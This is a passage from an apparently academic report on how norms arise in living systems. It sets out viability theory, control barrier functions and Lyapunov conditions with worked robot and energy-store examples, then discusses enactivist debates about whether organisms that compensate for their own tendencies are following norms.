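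Some sets, such as the shaded area in the food-and-water diagram, have corners, so a single smooth $h$ cannot describe them. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, gives a version of the theorem that covers such sets. At each point, the velocity must lie in the "contingent cone", roughly the directions in which one can set off without immediately leaving the set. At the corner where both food and water are at their limits, neither may fall. Away from the edge, the cone contains every direction, so the velocity is unrestricted. According to Aubin, mathematicians seem to have forgotten the theorem and then rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years.

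Di Paolo defines adaptivity as a system's capacity to act on tendencies towards and away from the limit of viability, preventing its future states from reaching the boundary with an "outward velocity". This last requirement is nearly the same as the condition in Nagumo's theorem. Although it is worded in terms of tendencies, the theorem shows that meeting it everywhere on the boundary is equivalent to never crossing the boundary. Di Paolo requires the system to succeed only in some circumstances, but he also requires it to distinguish the tendencies, whereas Nagumo's theorem applies regardless of what produces the velocity.

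The velocity is the sum of the tendency $g$ and the compensation $u$. For the energy store, the theorem therefore requires $u \ge -g$ at the limit, where not crossing the boundary and compensating for the tendency require the same thing. If the store would lose 3 units an hour without compensation, then at $E = 0$ the compensation must supply at least 3 units an hour.

The theorem also assumes that the edge itself is safe. If a store of exactly 0 already means death, the safe states do not include an edge at which to test the velocity, so the limit has to be set slightly above 0.

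### States that are within the limits but already lost

Nagumo's theorem tests whether a system stays within its limits. It doesn't provide a method for cases where the system can't do so from every starting state. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of energy an hour, is two hours from its charger, and has a lower energy limit of 0. With 1.5 units left, it has not crossed the limit, but it can no longer reach the charger in time. This has been true since its energy fell below 2 units.

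Aubin's viability theory deals with such cases. The viability kernel of a set of permitted states consists of the states from which at least one course of events keeps the system within the set forever. For a system that can choose its actions, these are the states from which some course of action keeps it within its limits. If the robot is $d$ hours from the charger, its kernel is $E \ge d$. (This assumes that it can stay at the charger or return there as often as it needs to.)

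*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a way to compute a kernel by repeatedly removing states. For the robot, we can do this in steps of one hour, starting with every state in which it has at least 0 units:

1. A robot with 0 units that is one hour from the charger breaks the limit whatever it does next, so we remove that state.
2. A robot with 1 unit that is two hours away can last another hour, but only by moving to a state with 0 units away from the charger. We have removed all such states, so we remove this one too.
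3. We then remove the state with 2 units at three hours' distance, and continue until every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state.

This leaves $E \ge d$. The robot at step 2 could avoid immediate failure but not eventual failure, so looking only one step ahead isn't enough.

For the kernel, the margin in Nagumo's theorem is $h = E - d$, the reserve of energy the robot would have left on reaching the charger. If the robot heads for the charger, $E$ and $d$ both fall by 1 an hour, so $h$ stays the same. If it stands still with its motors running, $h$ falls by 1 an hour, and if it drives away, $h$ falls by 2. The theorem requires that $h$ not fall when it is 0, so heading for the charger is then the only permitted action. The robot's energy $E$ falls equally fast in all three cases, so the norm at the edge of the kernel concerns the tendency of the reserve, not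 that of the energy store.

Ames and colleagues use the same margin, minus a minimum charge, for six robots that monitored an area for longer than their simulated batteries would last. *Control Barrier Functions* reports that the robots covered the area, avoided moving obstacles and recharged when they needed to.

Kernels also matter outside robotics. *Collective management of environmental commons* (2021) models a lake next to farmland, with one limit to protect the lake and another to protect the farmers' livelihood. From some states within both limits, even the most severe controls cannot prevent the system from breaking one of them, so either the lake becomes choked with algae or farming becomes unsustainable.

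The kernel differs from the viable region in Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell model, which contains the states from which the cell survives if its conditions stay fixed. The kernel contains the states from which at least one available course of action keeps the system alive. A precarious cell that can still reach food in time is therefore outside the viable region but inside the kernel. The lizard that has to keep moving between sun and shade has no viable region, but it has a kernel because moving back and forth keeps it alive.

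The deadline for a developing embryo's lungs also fits this framework. Aubin treats time as another variable, one that always increases at a rate of 1, so a deadline becomes an ordinary limit. If the lungs must reach a maturity of 10 by day 10 and can mature by at most 2 a day, lungs with a maturity below 6 on day 8 can no longer meet the deadline. The edge of the kernel is the minimum maturity needed each day to stay on schedule.

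### A rate rule for every safe state

Nagumo's theorem restricts the velocity only at the edge, which is late for an agent that cannot stop immediately. One way to involve the rest of the safe states would be to require $\dot{h} \ge 0$ everywhere. But then the energy store could never fall, and the robot could never do any work. A control barrier function is a margin $h$ for which the system can always satisfy a weaker rule. In its simplest form, the rule is

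$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. At the edge, the rule reduces to Nagumo's condition. Anywhere else, it guarantees that

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

so a margin that starts above zero never reaches it. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per hour, a store of 6 units will still hold at least 2.2 units after two hours. Ames and colleagues credit Aubin with the first rule of this type, in which $\alpha$ was 1.

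When a store is falling, dividing its margin by its rate of fall gives the time until it would reach its limit at its present rate. The store obeys the rule as long as this time is at least $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the store must always be at least two hours from its limit. Because the rule compares times, it doesn't require a common unit for food and water.

The rule also applies to a system that has already crossed the limit. If the margin $h$ is $-1$ and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the margin must rise by at least 0.5 per hour. Ames and colleagues value this because noise or model errors can push a real machine out of its safe set. In one sense, then, a system can fail and survive, provided that crossing the limit is not lethal. Ashby's blood-glucose threshold for secreting adrenaline would be a suitable limit.

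Engineers often use the rule as a filter that changes a controller's proposed action as little as possible to make it obey the rule. Ames and colleagues describe a test with a modified Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over unless its motors keep it balanced. Its tilt had to stay within 15 degrees. The motors could take at most 15 volts, so they could not catch a machine that was toppling too fast, even while its tilt was within the limit. The engineers therefore computed a smaller safe set of combinations of speed, tilt and rate of tilting. When somebody kicked the Segway, it stayed upright with the filter and fell over without it.

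The Segway's safe set is a boundary, but one of the quantities it limits is a rate. The same happens with a car that must stay in its lane. If it is $y$ metres from the edge and drifting towards it at $v$ metres per second, and can accelerate sideways by at most $a$, then a suitable margin is

$$h = y - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The last term is the distance the car needs to stop drifting. At 1 metre from the edge, with $v = 1$ and $a = 0.4$, it needs 1.25 metres, so it will leave the lane. Once the velocity counts as part of the car's state, a norm about its drift becomes a boundary in a larger space. One could do the same with any norm about rates, including $\dot{E} \ge -0.5E$, by plotting the rate on a second axis and shading the permitted half of the graph. This may make it too easy to turn tendencies into boundaries, because the limits Ashby and Beer had in mind were values of essential variables,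 which a line on this graph is not.

A limit also doesn't determine which rate rule to use. Ames and colleagues report that if some controller keeps a system within a bounded safe set, the system can satisfy a rule of this general form, with some increasing function of $h$ in place of $\alpha h$. In this sense, limits and rate rules are equivalent. But the function depends on the system and the controller. The rules $\dot{h} \ge -0.5h$ and $\dot{h} \ge -h$ both protect the same limit but let $h$ fall at different maximum rates, so adopting either one as a norm adds to the limit a restriction on how fast $h$ may fall.

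### Returning to a target

Staying within limits is different from returning to a target, such as 5 mM of blood glucose. Control theorists describe return with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and a system that keeps reducing it approaches the target. A common requirement is

$$\dot{V} \le -\gamma V$$

with $\gamma$ positive. For an energy store with a target of 8 units, one can use $V = (E - 8)^2$, so that $\dot{V} = 2(E - 8)\dot{E}$. Below 8, the store must rise, and above 8, it must fall. The further it is from the target, the faster it must move.

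Lyapunov's condition is much stricter than the barrier rule, although the two look similar and control barrier functions grew partly out of work on Lyapunov functions. Ames and colleagues point out that Lyapunov's condition keeps the system within one region around the target and also within every smaller region that the system enters. A robot that has charged to 8 units could therefore never leave the charger, because its store would fall as soon as it left. The barrier rule lets it leave and use most of its charge.

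Ames and colleagues describe a controller that uses both rules. It can break the target rule, with a penalty, but never the barrier rule. The robot therefore returns to its target unless doing so would break the barrier rule. The designer has to choose this ranking, because neither rule implies it.

### Comparing three energy stores

The norms give different results even in very simple cases. The table below compares three energy stores, each with a limit of 0 and a target of 8. The barrier rule uses $\alpha = 0.5$.

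| Store | Distance to limit | Time to limit at present rate | Fastest fall under barrier rule | Obeys barrier rule? | Distance from target | Moving towards target? |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 6 units, falling at 2 an hour | 6 | 3 hours | 3 an hour | Yes | 2 | No |
| 2 units, rising at 0.5 an hour | 2 | Never | 1 an hour | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| 3 units, falling at 2 an hour | 3 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 an hour | No | 5 | No |

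The limit alone permits all three stores and does not rank them. Ranked by distance to the limit, the store of 6 is best and the store of 2 is worst. Ranked by time to the limit, the store of 2 is best, because it is rising, and the store of 3 is worst. Only the store of 3 breaks the barrier rule, but this depends on $\alpha$. All three would obey the rule if $\alpha$ were 1, which requires one hour to spare, but the store of 6 would also break it if $\alpha$ were 0.3, which requires about 3.3 hours.

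The stores rank in the same order by distance from the target as by distance to the limit, but only because all of them are below 8. A store of 12 units would be the safest by distance to the limit but further from the target than the store of 6. The store of 2 is the furthest of the three from the target but the only one moving toward it. So a norm for states and a norm for changes can conflict even when both come from the same target.

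These figures are projections at the present rates, and taking the agent's options into account can reverse the ranking. Suppose the store of 3 belongs to a robot one hour from its charger, which it will reach with 1 unit left. Suppose the store of 6 belongs to a robot four hours from its charger that must use at least 2 units an hour. It will run out an hour before it arrives. The barrier rule flags the first robot, which will reach its charger, and passes the second, which can't. The rule should protect the edge of the kernel, but here it is applied to the energy store, and restricting the rate can't correct for a limit in the wrong place.

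### Which differences remain

A limit and the system's dynamics can together rank safe states, so boundaries are less crude than Barrett's complaint suggests. Ames and colleagues describe a margin that scores each state by the worst condition the system would meet if it followed a fixed backup plan. If the robot's plan is to head straight for its charger, the score is $E - d$. At 1 unit an hour, a robot with 4 units that is one hour away has 3 units to spare, while one with 6 units that is five hours away has only 1. Both are safe, but the robot with less energy scores higher. A different backup plan could give a different ranking. At a given distance from the charger, more energy always scores higher, so ranking a moderate reserve above a very large one requires a target or an upper limit, such as the one the monitoring robots had to prevent overcharging.

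Urgency depends on both a limit and rates of change, as with the three animals losing water. Aubin defines the exit time of a state as the longest that any course of events can keep the system within its limits. Exit time ranks states outside the kernel by how long the system can last. The robot with 1.5 units, two hours from its charger, has an exit time of an hour and a half. But every state in the kernel has an infinite exit time, so exit time, like the normative field in the viable region, does not rank them.

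The norms differ most in what an agent has to sense. An agent that can reverse its decline instantly only needs to detect that it has reached the edge. This was enough for the homeostat, because its relay responded at a critical angle that was still harmless. To enforce the barrier rule through its choices, an agent generally needs to know its margin and be able to tell how each action will change it. To stay within its kernel, the robot needs to know its energy store, its rate of use and its distance from the charger. Regulation towards a target can work with the error alone, because integral feedback matches a drift without measuring it.

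A system can also obey these rules without sensing anything. Some tanks drain at a rate proportional to their water level. If the rate is half the current content per hour, the level $h$ satisfies $\dot{h} = -0.5h$ exactly and never reaches zero. The mathematics describes which changes conform to a norm but leaves open how they come about.

### Does the normative field still need a boundary?

The normative field is the change in conditions that would bring a precarious cell back to the viable region in time. There is a good case that it only moves the boundary, although Barandiaran and Egbert present it as an alternative to rigid boundaries. The field measures the change needed to cross the edge of the viable region, and without that edge no change in food would count as the required one. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that their model still contains "rigid boundaries of a binary nature",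 such as the one between living and dead cells. They also describe the precarious region as a middle ground between two other boundaries, one with the viable region and one with the terminal region.

The edge of the viable region also satisfies the condition in Nagumo's theorem. At a food level of 1.4, the edge is the unstable equilibrium where the concentration of autocatalysts, $[A]$, is about 1.76. The velocity there is zero, so it does not point outward. This edge separates two basins of attraction, which are sets of states that lead to different equilibria. On this view, Barandiaran and Egbert have replaced the boundary "do not let $[A]$ reach zero" with a better one, "do not leave the basin of the living equilibrium".

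The opposing argument is that the protocell's metabolic rates determine where this edge lies, and the exact point of death has little effect. At a constant food level of 1.4, the kernel contains every cell with $[A]$ of at least 1.76, whether the cell dies at $[A] = 0.1$, 0.5 or 1. The lethal limit can therefore be ten times higher without changing the norm. By contrast, raising the robot's limit from 0 to 1 raises the energy it needs at two hours' distance from 2 to 3.

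Barandiaran and Egbert set the limit at $[A] = 0$, which a shrinking cell never quite reaches. If viability required only staying above zero, every living cell would be viable forever, even without food. They can call a shrinking cell precarious only because they consider where it is heading. Tendencies determine the edge of the basin, so it would be misleading to say that the boundary comes first and the tendencies only show how close the cell is to it.

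But tendencies alone do not determine which basin is the bad one. Imagine a cell that follows the same equation, but whose lower equilibrium is a dormant spore instead of death. Crossing the edge between the basins would then mean going dormant, which may be the best thing for a cell to do in a famine. The arrows of the normative field would be the same, but they would no longer show what the cell needs to survive. We can read them as norms only if we already know that one equilibrium is life and the other is death.

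Tendency-based norms therefore presuppose a distinction between persisting and ceasing to exist, but not always a known lethal value of some essential variable. This supports Barandiaran and Egbert's claim that norms are "not only" a matter of boundaries, but not the stronger view that tendencies could replace boundaries altogether. Boundaries depend on tendencies too. If an agent's energy store never lost any energy, it could still have a lethal limit at 0, but the agent would never have to do anything to avoid it.

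## Does compensating a tendency amount to following a norm?

A bacterium that swims away from starvation may only be doing what its chemistry makes it do. Even if tendencies help to determine where its limits lie, one can doubt that offsetting them has anything to do with norms. Di Paolo and Barandiaran and Egbert think that it does, and a compressed version of their reasoning goes like this:

1. The system exists only through its own activity.
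2. Some tendencies would end the system if nothing offset them.
3. The system offsets those tendencies.
4. Therefore the system ought, by its own standard, to offset them.

### Testing the steps

A growing bacterium exists only through its own activity, but this is not true of every living thing at every moment. Some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no metabolism. A defender of the argument can accept this, because a dormant spore also has very little to offset until it germinates.

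Whether a tendency would end the system depends on what counts as the same system. A well-fed bacterium grows until it divides, and the original cell no longer exists as a single cell. In that sense growth ends it, yet nobody thinks a bacterium should resist dividing. A defender of the view that compensating a tendency amounts to following a norm has to reply that the organisation must persist, and that both daughter cells carry it on.

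In their 2013 conference paper *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argue that enactivists identify the system circularly. Under the definition of agency they criticise, an agent makes itself an individual through its actions, a movement is an action only if it serves a norm, and the norm is to keep the individual going. This circularity would be a serious problem if we could pick out a bacterium only by its norms, but we can also pick it out by its chemistry. Barandiaran and Egbert's equation for their simulated cell contains concentrations and reaction rates but no term for a norm.

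The third step supports the conclusion less than one might expect. If a bacterium ought to offset its loss of energy, it still ought to when it fails. And if it could not fail, there would be little point in saying that it ought to succeed. The system's needs determine whether the norm applies, while its compensation matters to whether it follows the norm. Barandiaran and Egbert draw this distinction between establishing norms and following them.

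The remaining claim is that the bacterium must offset its losses if it is to go on existing. This conditional yields an "ought" only if continued existence is the standard for judging what the bacterium does. Defenders can reply that the bacterium must exist for there to be anything to judge. But a charity must also stay solvent to do anything, and solvency is not its purpose. Defenders could answer that the charity's founders gave it some other purpose, whereas a bacterium has no founders, so survival is the only candidate. Even then, the bacterium's activity may have no purpose.

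### Dispositions and mistakes

Heras-Escribano and his colleagues think that enactivists have confused norms with dispositions. A thing has a disposition if it would behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Sugar is soluble even when it lies under water in plastic wrap, because it would dissolve if the water reached it. To show how a norm differs, they describe a heavy smoker named Manolo, who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. His doctor warns him that he will probably develop a respiratory disease if he continues, and he stops, although he still has the urge. On their analysis, a norm from outside Manolo has inhibited a disposition within him, whereas a bacterium has only dispositions and nobody can correct it.

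Their other argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher has trained a pupil to add 2, using only numbers below 1,000. When the teacher asks for 1,000 + 2, the pupil answers 1,004, explaining that he understood the rule to be "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000", and so on. His answer fits every example the teacher gave him. If following a rule only meant acting on some interpretation of it, every answer would be right on one interpretation and wrong on another, and the words "right" and "wrong" would have no use. Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that a rule-follower must be able to distinguish what is correct from what merely seems correct. They believe that nobody can learn this distinction without being corrected by others.

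They accept that a cell's behaviour is goal-directed and may fail to keep the cell alive. But they deny that such a failure makes the behaviour incorrect, partly because they think we could not distinguish a failure of the cell's behaviour from the effects of a hostile environment. They therefore conclude that "the only wrong cell is the dead one".

We can answer much of this by appealing to graded tendencies. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, a cell that starts with too little catalyst dies even if it heads straight for the food, but a cell with more catalyst can survive from the same starting point by doing so. If this second cell swims away from the food and dies, we can attribute its death to its behaviour, because other behaviour available to it would have saved it. If it swims the wrong way for a while and then recovers, it was going wrong while it was alive. The paper's title is therefore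 false as a claim about success and failure.

The model also separates what a cell is disposed to do from what is good for it. A mutant that can no longer use food is still disposed to swim towards it, so the norm can't just be a redescription of how the cell moves. Heras-Escribano could reply that the norm still redescribes other dispositions, namely the metabolism's dispositions to collapse at one food level and recover at another. This seems right, since the normative field summarises what would happen to the cell under various conditions. The model shows that we can evaluate the dispositions that govern movement by those that govern survival, but it doesn't show why survival should be the standard.

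Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, examine Di Paolo's adaptivity in detail and reach much the same verdict. They compare the pupil's private understanding of addition with the way a bacterium is supposed to make sense of its surroundings. If whatever keeps an individual alive is right for that individual, then 1,004 is not a mistake, since the pupil can give that answer and live well. This is a good argument against deriving arithmetic from survival, and a problem for enactivists who hope to extend biological norms to all of cognition. But it leaves open whether survival determines which way a starving bacterium should swim.

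In the same paper, Heras-Escribano and colleagues relax the social condition, requiring only that other people could share a rule, even if nobody does. Robinson Crusoe could name the trees on his island and use the names consistently. A woman who keeps spilling milk from a carton can try holding it the other way round without anyone telling her to. A bacterium's need for sugar easily meets this weaker condition, because any competent biologist can check whether the cell is meeting that need.

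The bacterium still fails their requirement that the agent be able to realise it has made a mistake. It tumbles when the concentration of an attractant falls, and this often puts it on a better course, but nothing in the mechanism represents the old course as an error. Heras-Escribano and his colleagues compare such creatures with a two-year-old who uses swear words. They think we cannot evaluate the child in normative terms, because the child doesn't know there is a better way to speak.

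This is plausible for blame but not for every kind of standard, as the case of the sleeper and the carbon monoxide showed. Intermediate cases are also possible. Danón's *Animal Normativity* distinguishes creatures with only a "primitive normativity" from those that also have full thoughts about what ought to be done. A bacterium may lack even the primitive kind, but an animal could be sensitive to mistakes without having the concept of a rule.

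### Thermostats, flames and hurricanes

If offsetting a disturbance were enough to follow a norm, norms would be very common. A thermostat warms a cooling room, a candle flame straightens after a draught bends it, and a hurricane replaces the energy it loses to friction by drawing more from warm seawater. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe in *A Matter of Time* that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all behave in stable or recurrent ways, but the norms governing their persistence have different origins. They argue that if we attribute agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, we can no longer distinguish norms that a system generates from functions that a user assigns to it.

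An ordinary thermostat seems easy to exclude because its existence doesn't depend on its own activity: it stays on the wall whether the room is warm or cold. But a thermostat whose circuits would crack if the room froze would be maintaining a condition of its own existence, much as the argument requires. López-Díaz and Gershenson's stricter condition still excludes it, because they require an autonomous system to regenerate the structures that make it work. This thermostat protects its circuits from frost but can't replace them when they wear out.

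Enactivists often add that the system must be precarious. Heras-Escribano and colleagues take this to mean that the system's processes would tend to run down under the same physical conditions if its organisation did not sustain them. The chemical reactions in a bacterium stop soon after the cell falls apart, even if the water around it hasn't changed. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) break precariousness down into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate all three with the glider from Conway's Game of Life.

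A glider is fragile. It consists of five squares, and in one of its phases, four of them form an L and the fifth touches the L only at a corner. If we switch off the fifth square, the rules turn the L into a ring of six squares within three steps, and the ring never moves or changes again. The glider had no means of preventing this, so precariousness can occur without compensation. The reverse is also possible, since an ordinary thermostat compensates without being precarious in this sense.

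Requiring precariousness does not exclude hurricanes either. The blog post *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) describes hurricanes and sand dunes as precarious, and treats life as an extreme example of something that also occurs in non-living nature. It is also unclear whether being able to perish makes a thing's survival good. Weber and Varela inferred from the precariousness of organisms that they affirm their own existence, but Barrett questions whether precariousness supports that conclusion.

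Two further conditions are the distinct, mutually maintaining parts that Mossio, Saborido and Moreno require for functions and the partly independent regulator that Barandiaran and Moreno require for adaptivity. The table applies all these conditions to the examples.

| System | Would end without its own activity? | Offsets some disturbances? | Produces distinct parts that maintain one another? | Has a partly independent regulator? |
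|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hurricane | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Glider | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium meets all the conditions. This is weak evidence that the conditions are correct, because philosophers adopted them partly to include cells and exclude flames. We need an independent reason to think they have to do with norms.

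The reason for requiring a regulator is that a standard for behaviour applies most naturally to a system that could have behaved differently in the same surroundings. A bacterium can run or tumble, and in a given place one of these may help while the other does harm. By contrast, a flame blown out by a draught had no other response that would have kept it alight, so although we can describe what it needed, it is hard to find anything it did wrong.

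The requirement for distinct parts lets us identify which part has failed, which matters when we attribute a malfunction to a heart or an enzyme. It has less to do with right and wrong, and it doesn't explain why the survival of the whole should be the standard.

### Who benefits?

A system can maintain itself even if nothing benefits from it. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that a process has a purpose only if it serves the good of some beneficiary, and that organisational accounts assume a beneficiary without explaining where it comes from. He describes a chemical cycle in which molecule A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The cycle sustains itself, but it is hard to name anything that benefits. The original molecules do not, because the cycle produces other molecules of the same types, and the type or the set of molecules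 is only an abstraction, which cannot benefit either.

If he is right, this is a problem for Barandiaran and Egbert, whose simulated metabolism is a single autocatalytic reaction. The normative field would then show what the reaction requires to continue, but there would be no one who needs it to continue.

García-Valdecasas also argues that being necessary for an effect does not give a part a purpose. Hearts are as necessary for heart attacks as they are for circulation. This example does little to weaken the organisational account, which already excludes heart attacks because they do not help to maintain the body. His stronger point is that the account's defenders disagree among themselves. Two of them, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, accept somewhat reluctantly that flames and similar structures might be non-biological cases of self-determination.

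García-Valdecasas prefers teleodynamics, a theory developed by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Deacon asks how life could arise from self-organising processes, which tend to destroy the conditions for their own existence. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape by burning the wax it depends on. According to the principle of maximum entropy production, such processes organise themselves in ways that use up the available energy differences as fast as possible. This principle goes beyond the second law of thermodynamics and is more controversial.

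His answer is that two such processes can become linked so that each stops the other from running to its end. He illustrates this with the autogen, a hypothetical structure somewhat like a virus without genes:

1. A group of molecules speed up one another's production.
2. One by-product of these reactions assembles itself into a shell, as the proteins in a virus's coat do.
3. The shell forms most readily where the reactions are fastest, so it tends to enclose the molecules that produced it.
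4. The shell keeps the molecules together, but it also cuts them off from fresh material, so the reactions stop.
5. If the shell breaks where there is fresh material, the reactions start again and produce a new shell. If the contents scatter, they may form more than one autogen.

The shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart, and the catalysts keep the supply of shell molecules from running out. García-Valdecasas regards the link between the two processes as a higher-order constraint (an organisational constraint in this report's terms), and the integrity of the resulting whole as the beneficiary. He denies that whirlpools, tornadoes and candle flames have purposes, because they depend on external conditions and have a basic tendency to eliminate themselves.

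The autogen is a helpful example of processes that limit each other's tendencies, but it is less clear that it provides a beneficiary. An organisational theorist could argue that the autogen already fits their account, since its catalysts and its shell are distinct structures that help to maintain each other. García-Valdecasas would answer that only the higher-order constraint turns these structures into an individual. But a soap bubble is also a physical whole, and we don't usually think that anything is good for one. If "benefit" just means that the whole persists, organisational accounts can name a beneficiary too, and if it means more, the autogen's chemistry does not supply it. García-Valdecasas himself raises the worry that teleodynamics takes benefit for granted.

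The autogen also does very little by Di Paolo's standard, because no process in it responds while its shell is weakening. It rebuilds itself only after the shell has broken, and if there is no fresh material nearby, its contents drift away. Deacon's model may show how a self-repairing individual could arise, but that individual doesn't distinguish tendencies that threaten it from those that don't.

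### Following a gradient of value

Barrett earlier objected that, on Di Paolo's account, an organism only ever aims to restore itself, so any improvement in its organisation after a crisis is luck. He has since argued that to be guided by a norm, a system must distinguish better conditions from worse ones when it acts, and this distinction must influence what it does. It isn't enough that the behaviour has good results by chance or that natural selection favoured it.

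Barrett models this on the way we feel preferences. Someone in an uncomfortable chair shifts about because one position feels worse than another, and needs no ideal posture in mind. Together, such differences form a gradient of value that a person can move along without knowing where it leads. The difficulty is explaining how something without feelings could do the same.

He uses this demand to compare three minimal models. Barandiaran and Egbert's cell has something like a gradient of value, since the normative field measures how much the cell's conditions must improve. But the cell responds to food, according to a rule the modellers added, rather than to the field.

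The next model is physical. James Dixon, Benjamin De Bari and their colleagues placed metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and applied a high voltage. In one experiment, at 26,000 volts, the beads formed a branching, tree-like structure within about 45 seconds. Such structures repair themselves after damage, move towards sources of charge and change shape to get past obstacles. They tend towards arrangements that produce entropy faster, and these arrangements also happen to preserve the tree. The structures are very responsive, but it is unclear whose norm their responses serve. The experimenters supply the voltage, the oil and the dish, and under other conditions the same tendency might not preserve the tree.

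The remaining model, the autogen, is more plausibly an individual, but it lacks the tree's ability to adjust to small differences in its surroundings.

Barrett proposes that an organism could solve the problem by following a proxy, a gradient that it already responds to and that roughly matches what is good for it. Food concentration is the simulated cell's proxy. Some such shortcut seems unavoidable, because no organism can sense everything that affects its survival. People, for instance, cannot feel lethal levels of radiation. But Barrett adds that the processes that maintain the individual must also direct how it follows the gradient, because otherwise the proxy matches the organism's good only by coincidence.

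The proposal fits the behaviour of bacteria well, since Macnab and Koshland's cells reacted to serine in the water and not to an essential variable. A proxy can also rank one condition above another when the normative field has the same value in both. For a simulated cell at its living equilibrium, the field is zero at food levels of both 1.4 and 2, but the cell becomes precarious after a drop of about 0.3 from the first level and about 0.9 from the second. By continuing to climb to higher food levels, the cell gains a safety margin that the field does not measure. In McShaffrey and Beer's model, however, too much food can make a cell burst, so a proxy that works well over one range of food levels can be fatal over another.

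It is harder to explain what makes food a proxy for value rather than something the cell happens to follow. If the explanation is that following food helped the cell's ancestors survive, the account relies on past selection, which Barrett wanted to avoid. If the explanation is that the cell's present metabolism keeps its behaviour in line with its needs, the cell should stop swimming towards the food once it can no longer use it.

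This test makes Barrett's demand more precise but also quite strict. A bacterium whose chemotaxis is independent of its metabolism would fail, however reliably it found food. We could accept that such a cell only conforms to norms without following them, or we could require only that an organism's behaviour usually tracks its needs. This weaker requirement would bring back many of the lucky and merely inherited successes that Barrett excluded. Barandiaran and Egbert's definition of norm-following as a correlation with the field is closer to the weaker requirement, although they share Barrett's doubt that a system which follows norms blindly is really an agent.

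### Explanation and "ought"

The claim that organisms have to compensate for tendencies is well supported as part of an explanation. It helps explain why one bacterium dies in a pond where another survives, and which change in the water would have saved the first. It also helps explain why the second is still there, since it would have died if it had stopped compensating. These explanations work even if norms have no causal power of their own. Heras-Escribano and his colleagues could accept most of them, but would describe them in terms of dispositions and goal-directed behaviour.

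The word "ought" is more difficult. A cancer cell that evades a patient's immune system exists through its own activity and offsets a threat that would destroy it. By the argument we started with, it is doing what it ought to do by its own standard. An oncologist can agree with all of this and still kill the cell without making a mistake. We can use the cell's standard to judge how the cell is faring, but that standard gives the oncologist no reason to help it. The standard doesn't give the cell a reason either, if a reason must be something one can consider and reject.

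The premise that an organism acts for the sake of its survival would narrow this gap, but none of the accounts establishes it. Self-production, precariousness and linked processes limit which systems the premise could apply to, and an account can be right about these limits even if the premise is false. For many purposes we don't need this premise. Chemistry determines whether "this bacterium must offset its loss of energy if it is to live" is true, and we can use "going badly for the bacterium" to mean that it is failing to offset that loss.

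Anyone who wants a stronger "ought" has to answer the claim in *Enactivism, action and normativity* that norms cannot rest on any facts, because evaluating is a different activity from describing. If that is correct, neither a more detailed model of metabolism nor facts about communities will help. It is also just a fact that people correct one another, and Heras-Escribano and his colleagues accept that a community's agreement is not sufficient for a norm. They hold that when we describe a bacterium as searching for something or avoiding it, we are interpreting its behaviour. On that view, "the bacterium turned the wrong way" can still be a reasonable evaluation, and the cell's chemistry can still be our reason for making it.

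## Norms beyond survival, and organisms whose essential variables change

In the models described so far, boundaries and tendencies both presuppose a fixed list of what keeps the organism alive. But what an organism needs can change during its life. A caterpillar eats leaves, for example, while the butterfly it becomes drinks nectar. Norms in these models also serve only to protect survival. That fits a bacterium, but people apologise for jumping a queue, which breaks a norm that no one's survival depends on.

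### Bodies that change what they need

In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) argues that no fixed set of essential variables defines a living thing. An early embryo is a bundle of similar cells with no heart, so it has no blood pressure to keep within limits. When enough of them crowd together, some short-horned grasshoppers change their bodies and behaviour and become swarming locusts. About 500 species of fish can change sex. Even a single *E. coli* cell that has been living on glucose can start making the enzymes to digest lactose when glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful.

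Someone who thinks like Ashby could answer that the bacterium's essential variable was always energy and that only the source has changed. A more elaborate answer is that a fixed higher-level rule determines which variables matter at each stage of life, much as a computer follows fixed rules for changing its own settings.

Nave replies that such a rule would have to cover every possible stage in advance, and that organisms acquire possibilities nobody could have predicted from their structure. Bacteria pass one another small rings of DNA, and one of the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose may have arrived this way. The new gene's effect depended on the genes the cell already had. Nave also gives the example of an ancient aquatic animal that could use its bony fins for walking only once its surroundings dried out. By contrast, a physicist can calculate how a longer string will change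 any pendulum's motion without knowing what other objects are nearby.

This is a strong argument against a complete list of variables for all time, but a weaker one against a list for the present moment. Once the bacterium has the gene, its metabolism determines how much lactose it needs. Nave's own position allows for this, since she holds that a state is viable for an organism if it is compatible with how the organism produces itself at that time. The boundary is then the loss of self-production, and the food levels or temperatures at which this happens change as the organism changes. The tendency is the decay of the organism's parts, which it compensates for by rebuilding them.

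Nave also denies that stability is good in itself. Dormant bacterial spores can last for thousands of years, and a few Buddhist monks in Japan have mummified themselves. Both conditions are very stable, yet she thinks a feeding bacterium is doing better than the spore and much better than the monk. The monk clearly supports her point, but the spore is a harder case, because dormancy may be a bacterium's best option when food is scarce.

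Spores also complicate Nave's contrast between organisms and machines, because a spore can shut down and restart much as a machine can. The control centre of Britain's electricity grid keeps the network at 400 kilovolts and needs power from that network to work. If the power fails for long enough, the centre stops, but its transistors stay intact and it can start again later. Nave argues that a cell without energy falls apart for good, which is true of most cells but not of spores.

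### The free energy principle

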